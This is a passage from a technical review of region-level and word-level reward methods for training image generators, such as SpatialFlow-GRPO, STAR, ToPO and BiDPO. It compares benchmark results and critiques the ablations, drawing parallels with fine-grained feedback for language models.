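Their reward model, SFReward, outputs a box, a label and scores for each edited region, plus a score for how well the background stayed the same. The reward for a region is:

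R_region = √(local score × quality of the whole picture) / C

C is a constant. The local score measures whether the edit succeeded without changing too much. Naturalness and artifacts still get one score for the whole picture, so an extra finger lowers the reward for the shirt and the tree too. SpatialFlow-GRPO therefore gives localized credit for following instructions, but not for avoiding artifacts.

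Each region's final advantage is a mixture:

A_mix = (1 − α) · A_picture + α · A_region

Training starts with α at 0 and raises it to 0.5 over the first 500 steps. Yang and colleagues also give small regions extra weight by raising each region's area to the power 0.7 before calculating its share of the total. In a grid of 4,096 cells, this increases the contribution of a 64-cell region from 1.6% to about 5%.

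The Flow-GRPO baseline uses the same reward model, data and sampling settings, but trains on SFReward's score for the whole picture. GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit-Bench test general editing, and MultiEditBench uses instructions with two to five edits.

| Generator and training | GEdit-Bench | ImgEdit-Bench | MultiEditBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGen2, original | 6.42 | 3.44 | 6.41 |
| OmniGen2, Flow-GRPO | 6.99 | 3.66 | 7.52 |
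| OmniGen2, SpatialFlow-GRPO | 7.29 | 3.74 | 8.11 |
| FLUX.2-klein-4B, original | 6.58 | 3.42 | 7.85 |
| FLUX.2-klein-4B, Flow-GRPO | 6.73 | 3.50 | 7.97 |
| FLUX.2-klein-4B, SpatialFlow-GRPO | 6.80 | 3.53 | 8.04 |

The improvement over Flow-GRPO is consistent. It is largest for OmniGen2 on instructions with several edits, where one would expect separate scores to help most. For FLUX.2-klein-4B, the improvement is at most 0.07 points on any test.

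In the ablation on GEdit-Bench, training with the single score improved OmniGen2 by 0.57 points, while region advantages alone improved it by 0.50. Combining the two, with regions weighted by area, gave a gain of 0.62. Changing the weights and gradually introducing the regional signal raised the gain to 0.87. Yang and colleagues conclude that region rewards can amplify local noise and need a global score to preserve composition and identity.

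Much of the final gain thus came from giving edited regions more weight in training. The ablation doesn't include a version with these weights and the ordinary single-score advantage, so it's unclear how much of the gain requires separate scores for each region.

### STAR: one score, spread by attention

*STAR* (Shen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) keeps Flow-GRPO's single advantage for text-to-image generation and changes only its weight across the image, applying it more strongly to the parts related to the prompt. It needs no heatmaps, boxes or additional reward model, because the generator's own attention layers already link image positions to prompt words.

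For a prompt such as "a photo of a red bicycle", the method drops "a photo of" and averages the attention that each latent cell gives to the remaining words. At each denoising step, this produces a map H, which the method rescales to run from 0 to 1. The advantage at cell u is then:

A(u) = A · (1 + (λ − 1) · H(u))

A is the advantage of the whole picture and λ is at least 1. If λ is 3, the cells most related to the bicycle get three times the advantage of the least related ones. The map changes from step to step as the picture takes shape, so the method doesn't have to project boxes from the finished image back onto the early steps.

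Shen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the same three tasks as the original Flow-GRPO experiments:

| Task | Flow-GRPO | Flow-GRPO with STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, counts, colours and positions (GenEval) | 95% | 97.6% |
| Written text in the picture | 92% | 97.6% |
| PickScore | 23.31 | 23.60 |

The error rate on GenEval fell by half. Accuracy in giving the right attributes to the right objects improved most clearly, from 86% to 94%, while accuracy on positions fell slightly, from 99% to 98%. The PickScore gain means a user would prefer the new picture about 57% of the time. Training took less than 2% longer.

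STAR marks the parts of a picture that the prompt describes, whether or not they are drawn correctly. In the violinist example, B's six-fingered hand is part of the violinist and B has a positive advantage, so STAR could reinforce the hand up to three times as strongly as the background. The method relies on other groups of pictures to correct this. It also can't link the error of a missing dog to a particular place, because the picture has no dog for the attention for "dog" to focus on.

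These results are evidence that credit assignment can improve without region labels, but they lack an important control. The multiplier is never below 1, so STAR increases the reward's total strength relative to the unchanged KL penalty. Comparing STAR with a uniform multiplier that has the same average, or with randomly shuffled versions of the same maps, would show whether location matters. Shen and colleagues instead compare ways of building the map and choices of attention layer. Their variants performed similarly, and maps from the first ten layers or the last eight also helped.

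DenseGRPO, which uses a separate reward for each denoising step, reached a PickScore of 24.64 on the same generator. The training setups may differ in other ways, but this suggests that step-level rewards can be at least as useful as region-level ones.

### Judges that give one number

Of the training methods in this section that use location, only Focus-N-Fix had people judge the results. Guo and colleagues used three automated scores, and Zhang and colleagues used five. Shen and colleagues tested each generator with the same kind of score used to train it. In MultiEditBench, GPT-4.1 rates the finished picture as a whole.

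Most of these judges give each picture a single score, so they are poor tests of whether local faults have become less common. PickScore barely reflects detail, and a generator could learn to draw hands correctly without its score changing much. The small gains above may therefore understate the benefit of region-level feedback. They may also be unrelated to local faults, since brighter colours can raise a preference score too.

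A better test would have people mark faults on pictures from both generators without knowing which generator made them. Annotators often disagree about exact boxes, but the test could compare the share of pictures in which most of them find an obvious fault. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison of repaired pictures, using their own detector instead of people. It found 38% fewer faults after repairs based on its boxes and 31% fewer after repairs based on the caption alone. Human marks would be more convincing, because the same detector had guided the better-scoring repairs.

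### Equal labelling time

The experiments also leave open whether region labels are worth collecting. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, both versions used ImageDoctor, which had already learned from the full RichHF-18K annotations, so even the version without heatmaps depended on that human work. The comparison only shows the effect of leaving region labels out of the generator's training when a developer already has them.

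Region labels can also make a single score more accurate. Yang and colleagues trained two versions of SFReward on the same source data, one with region-level annotations and one with only whole-picture annotations. Accuracy on whole-picture comparisons in EditReward-Bench was 76.0% with the region-level annotations and 69.9% without them. Their Flow-GRPO baseline trains on a single score from the more accurate version, so it already benefits from region labels. The region-level annotations included scores and explanations from Gemini 3 Pro as well as human-drawn boxes, so the boxes may not be the only cause of the improvement.

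A test with equal annotation time would train one generator on region labels and another on the whole-image choices that people could make in the same time. At ten seconds per choice, people could make about 390,000 choices in the 1,085 hours spent on SDG-30K, and about 1.1 million in the 3,000 hours spent on RichHF-18K. None of the experiments above compares generators trained on these two kinds of data.

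## Training the generator with word-level feedback

Researchers tried word-level feedback on language models before image generators, and they ran some comparisons that nobody has yet run for images. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared rewards for parts of an answer with one reward for the whole.

Their cleanest test used an automated toxicity detector as the reward model. GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. One version received a single reward for the finished text, and the other received a reward after every sentence, equal to the toxicity score before that sentence minus the score after it. These sentence rewards add up to the same total as the single reward, apart from a constant, so the two versions differed only in how the reward was distributed across the text. Average toxicity fell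 from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also kept the text more fluent.

In a second experiment, annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive passages, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information in paragraph-length answers to questions. Three reward models trained on these marks checked each clause for irrelevance, each sentence for false statements, and the whole answer for completeness. The same annotators also chose between pairs of answers, and their choices were used to train an ordinary reward model. Each kind of feedback took about six minutes per question, so the experiment is close to the equal-time comparison that the image experiments lack.

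On 200 test questions, people preferred the answer from the model trained on marks 61 times (30.5%) and the answer from the model trained on choices 49 times (24.5%), a gap that chance could easily produce. The evidence on particular faults is stronger. The model trained on marks made fewer false statements, and its answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. However, it also had three reward models instead of one, so the gain may come from measuring separate qualities rather than from locating the errors.

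When information is missing from an answer, annotators have no part of the answer to mark, just as they have no region to mark when a dog is missing from an image. Wu and colleagues had annotators mark the sentences in the source material that the answer should have used, but the completeness reward still applied to the whole answer.

### Later results for language models

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had people highlight phrases they liked or disliked in two answers and then choose the better answer. Highlighting raised the time per pair of answers from 419 to 455 seconds. A language model then rewrote the disliked phrases one at a time, and each rewrite formed a preference pair with the version before it. In human comparisons, the model trained on these pairs had an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for a model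 trained on the choices alone. This 169-point gap corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons, though its 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points.

Annotators' agreement on exact phrases was negligible, yet training on the phrases still helped. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that annotators didn't have to mark every fault, so two people could mark different phrases and still accept each other's marks. This is mildly encouraging for region marks on images, which also match poorly between annotators. Highlighting phrases added little work, but this is less likely to be true of marking regions, because people can compare two pictures in seconds, whereas reading two long answers takes minutes with or without highlighting.

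Finer rewards are not always better. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, trained the small model Phi3-mini with rewards at four levels of detail. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test, and adjusted the win rates for answer length:

| What receives a reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Whole answer | 27.1% |
| Each sentence | 25.6% |
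| Each token | 27.8% |
| Each short phrase | 31.1% |
| Whole answer, using the average of the phrase rewards | 27.2% |

The last row is the kind of control that BoxFlow-GRPO lacks. It uses the same reward model as the row above but combines that model's output into one number, and the improvement disappears. This is some direct evidence that distributing the reward matters for text. The phrase rewards came from choices between whole answers, without any human marks. *SCAR* (2025) and *S2T-RLHF* (2026) also divide a whole-answer reward among the answer's parts, and *SCAR* reports faster training and higher final rewards than with an undivided reward.

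### A marked word is not part of the picture

In all these experiments, the model generated the marked words itself, each with a known probability that training can lower. An image generator, however, does not generate the words in its prompt. If someone marks "yellow" in the prompt "a yellow cat on a red sofa" because the picture shows a black cat, training has to change what the generator draws for "yellow". This requires a link from the word to a region of the picture, to a property that a model can check, or to another caption that fits the picture better.

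Lettering is an exception because the requested words also appear in the picture. *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* introduces a reward model that scores each piece of text separately. Its training method compares a subtitle's score with the scores of the same subtitle in other pictures, then applies the resulting advantage to the subtitle's part of the latent grid. A garbled subtitle therefore no longer lowers the credit for a well-drawn title.

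For ordinary prompts, Liang and colleagues left training on misaligned words to future work, and no published method appears to train a generator directly on people's labels of such words. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization*. They gave GPT-4o the marked words and misalignment heatmaps from RichHF-18K and had it write instructions for repairing the images. They also tried written critiques from LLaVA-Critic, a VLM trained to evaluate images. After comparing how reward models scored the repaired images, they chose the critiques and used them to build 100,000 preference pairs for Diffusion-DPO. They used the human word labels only in that comparison, not to train the generator.

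Human labels of prompt elements can also influence a generator indirectly. UnifiedReward was trained partly on the element labels in EvalMuse, but a generator trained on its ratings receives one number per picture.

### Asking about each element of the prompt

The most common substitute for human word labels is a list of questions about the prompt, as in the faithfulness reward of Ban and colleagues. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) similarly sets the reward to the share of checks that the picture passes.

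Other methods combine the answers differently. *AlphaGRPO* (2026) averages the answers about content and those about quality separately, multiplies the two averages and takes the square root. *LatentUM* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of the correct answers, so one failed check can make the whole reward low. The November 2026 generator described in *WeLM-Image* (2026) gets its reward for matching the prompt from a checklist, and three other VLMs judge aesthetics, lettering and naturalness. *Visual Jev Rewards* (2026) applies the idea to pictures that must combine several reference subjects, and again gives GRPO one number per picture.

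Suppose the generator makes four pictures for the yellow-cat prompt, and a VLM checks whether each picture has a cat, whether the cat is yellow, whether there is a sofa, whether the sofa is red, and whether the cat is on the sofa.

| Picture | Average of the answers | Advantage | Product of the answers | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: black cat, red sofa | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| B: yellow cat, red sofa | 1.0 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |
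| C: yellow cat, blue sofa | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D: black cat, blue sofa | 0.6 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |

An ordinary preference score could do worse than either rule. If A has the most attractive lighting, it may get the highest score in the group, and training would then reinforce the black cat. With the average, A's advantage is zero, so the generator learns nothing from A even though the VLM answered "no" to the question about yellow. The product penalises the correct red sofa along with the black cat.

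Keeping the answers separate would give a more useful signal. On the question about yellow, A and D have an advantage of −1, and B and C have +1. On the question about red, A and B have +1, and C and D have −1. Training could apply the first set of advantages to the cat and the second to the sofa, so that A's cat gets −1 and its sofa +1. But if training adds the two advantages and applies the sum to the whole picture, A gets zero again.

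This limits what a more detailed reward can achieve. Asking questions can make the reward more accurate. Over many groups, the generator learns to draw yellow cats even from the average of the answers, because B and C together do better than A and D. Separate answers improve credit assignment only if training applies them to different parts of the picture or different denoising steps.

### Reading the prompt back from the picture

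A VLM can also score each word without any questions. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, show a picture to an unmodified VLM with the request "Describe this image in detail." They then measure how strongly the VLM would predict the original prompt as the description:

R(x, c) = (1/n) · Σ log p(c_t | earlier words of the prompt, picture x)

The prompt c has n tokens, and c_t is one of them. The VLM processes the picture and prompt once and outputs a probability for every token, without generating any text.

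For example, suppose the VLM gives "yellow" a probability of 0.30 after seeing a yellow cat and 0.01 after seeing a black one. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 3.4, and this difference can be traced to that word. But the formula averages over the whole prompt. If each of the seven words is one token and the other probabilities stay the same, the reward falls by 0.49. In a 300-token caption, it would fall by only 0.011, and small changes in the other tokens could easily hide it. In either case, the generator receives only the average, which doesn't show which word caused the drop.

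Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-32B as the VLM and trained two recent generators. Gemini 3 Flash compared pictures before and after training on 2,000 detailed captions:

| Generator and reward | Trained model wins | Original wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image, PromptEcho | 61.5% | 34.7% | 3.8% |
| Qwen-Image-2512, PromptEcho | 53.3% | 37.0% | 9.7% |
| Z-Image, score written by the same VLM | 28.0% | 31.3% | 40.8% |

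The last row shows that results depend heavily on how a judgement is extracted from the VLM. When asked for a score, the VLM often gave the same one to every picture generated from a prompt, which leaves GRPO-style training nothing to learn from. The probabilities vary continuously, so they can separate similar pictures.

The test captions came from the same source as the training captions, and the VLM that supplied the reward wrote both. Results on other tests suggest that the improvement is more general. On GenEval, Z-Image rose from 0.75 to 0.82 and Qwen-Image-2512 from 0.74 to 0.79. All these evaluations were automated, and Gemini's comparison explicitly excluded visual quality. Descriptions rarely include the number of fingers on a hand, so this kind of reward probably does little to prevent artifacts.

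*Read It Back* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) developed nearly the same reward and looked at individual words. When the prompt asked for two cats and the picture had five, the probability of "Two" fell most. When a chair replaced a guitar, the probability of "guitar" fell most. Each example used only four pairs of pictures, but the drop occurred at the right word without any human labels.

They also tested normalising each token's score before averaging, which made no consistent difference. GenEval fell from 89.5 to 88.4, while on a second benchmark, TIIF-Bench, short prompts fell from 85.1 to 84.9 and long prompts rose from 84.3 to 85.1. If every token's score is divided by the same number, the average of the token advantages equals the ordinary advantage of the whole prompt, apart from its scale, so no consistent difference is expected. Dividing by a different number for each token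 changes more than the scale, but this version scored lower than the ordinary advantage on all three tests. Every version still gave the whole picture one advantage, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether sending each word's signal to its own region would help.

The same study compares these rewards on BAGEL, a model that both reads and generates images:

| Reward | Training algorithm | GenEval | Short prompts | Long prompts |
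|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| HPSv3, one preference score | AlphaGRPO | 83.4 | 78.5 | 77.1 |
| Questions from *AlphaGRPO* | AlphaGRPO | 85.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 |
| Questions from *AlphaGRPO* | AWM | 88.0 | 83.3 | 83.7 |
| Probability of the prompt | AWM | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |

With the same algorithm, training with questions as the reward scored 0.4 to 2.4 points higher than training with the preference score. Changing the algorithm added another three to four points, more than replacing the questions with prompt probabilities did. Comparisons between published methods that differ in both reward and algorithm can therefore make a new reward look much better than it is.

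### Using attention to find the words that matter

*ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) connects words to places in the picture, starting from ordinary preference pairs. It adds the same noise to the preferred and rejected pictures and has the original generator denoise both. Where the generator's errors differ between the two, the pictures probably differ in a way that the generator responds to. Cross-attention then links those places to prompt words. Words linked to large differences get more weight, and the method passes these weights back to the places that attend to those words. This produces a map that weights the Diffusion-DPO loss across the latent grid, together with a separate weight for each denoising step.

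If the preferred picture has a yellow cat and the rejected one a black cat, the map should give the cat more weight than a wall the prompt never mentions. But the map can't show why someone chose the picture. If the sofas also differ, the cat and the sofa will both get extra weight, even if the person cared only about the cat.

Sixteen people compared images that Stable Diffusion XL generated from 300 prompts, without knowing which training method was behind each one. They preferred ToPO to Diffusion-DPO 63.3% of the time overall and 65.3% of the time for faithfulness to the prompt. This is useful evidence because few experiments on localised training include human judgements. However, ToPO also weights the denoising steps and adds a second loss term, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of word-level feedback.

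Ablations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 separate these parts, with one training run each:

| Weights in the loss | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.54 | 50.9% |
| Without the word weights | 21.37 | 50.3% |
| Same weights, randomly rearranged | 21.38 | 49.3% |
| Uniform weights | 21.24 | 47.1% |

Rearranging the weights, a control that STAR lacks, keeps their values but removes their link to the picture. About half of the improvement over uniform weights remained after the rearrangement, so only the other half can come from putting the weights in the right places. The word weights themselves raised PickScore by 0.17, which corresponds to winning about 54% of comparisons under PickScore's formula, and raised GenEval by less than one point.

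### Captions that differ in a few words

BiDPO, by Liu and colleagues (a different team from PromptEcho's), singles out the faulty word by comparing two captions for the same picture. The picture of the black cat on the red sofa matches "a black cat on a red sofa" but not "a yellow cat on a red sofa". The loss has the same form as Diffusion-DPO's, but it compares the generator's errors on one picture with two captions instead of on two pictures. The captions differ only in the cat's color, so the comparison mostly concerns "black" and "yellow". Training with this loss should make the generator more likely to produce the black cat from the first caption and less likely to produce it from the second.

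BiDPO also uses a second picture, in which an editing model has turned the cat yellow, and reverses the roles of the captions. The generator thus sees each caption once as a match and once as a mismatch. Liu and colleagues built 94,502 such edited pictures automatically, without human preference labels. They trained Stable Diffusion XL on part of this set and on some real photographs, and tested each component on three benchmarks of complex prompts:

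| Training | T2I-CompBench | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 53.3 | 73.4 |
| Contrast between pictures only | 45.6 | 53.0 | 75.7 |
| Contrast between captions only | 13.5 | 4.7 | 24.0 |
| Both pictures and both captions | 53.1 | 60.7 | 77.5 |
| The same, with a region mask | 54.4 | 62.1 | 78.8 |

Training on the caption contrast alone nearly destroyed the generator. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of visual guidance. The generator can also lower this loss by making its predictions for the mismatched caption arbitrarily bad, which may explain the failure. In the full method, the same caption is also the correct one for the other picture, so this strategy would raise the loss there. CH-Wang and colleagues saw a similar breakdown in language models when they used DPO on answers that differed by a single edit.

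A caption contrast can work, though. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* trains Stable Diffusion 1.5 to prefer an image's real caption to one that a language model has altered, for example by changing "inside" to "outside". It reports better preference scores and prompt matching than ordinary Diffusion-DPO. The generator first had supervised fine-tuning on a large set of captioned images, which may have made it more stable.

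BiDPO's region mask adds a further 1.3 to 1.4 points on each benchmark. It gives the edited object a weight of 1 in the loss and everything else 0.5. If the edited object covers a quarter of the picture, the mask raises its share of the total weight from 25% to 40%. An object detector and the known edit determine where the mask goes.

Liu and colleagues did not use the mask for examples about counts or positions, which depend on the whole picture, so comparing results across categories gives a rough check on whether the mask caused the improvement. The T2I-CompBench results suggest that it did: with the mask, colour, shape and texture improved by 2.3 to 3.0 points, while positions gained only 0.2 and counts fell by 0.5. On GenEval, however, counting improved and colours did not change. The mask also reduces the total weight of the loss, and the ablation doesn't test a misplaced mask, so part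 of the small gain may not depend on where the mask is placed.
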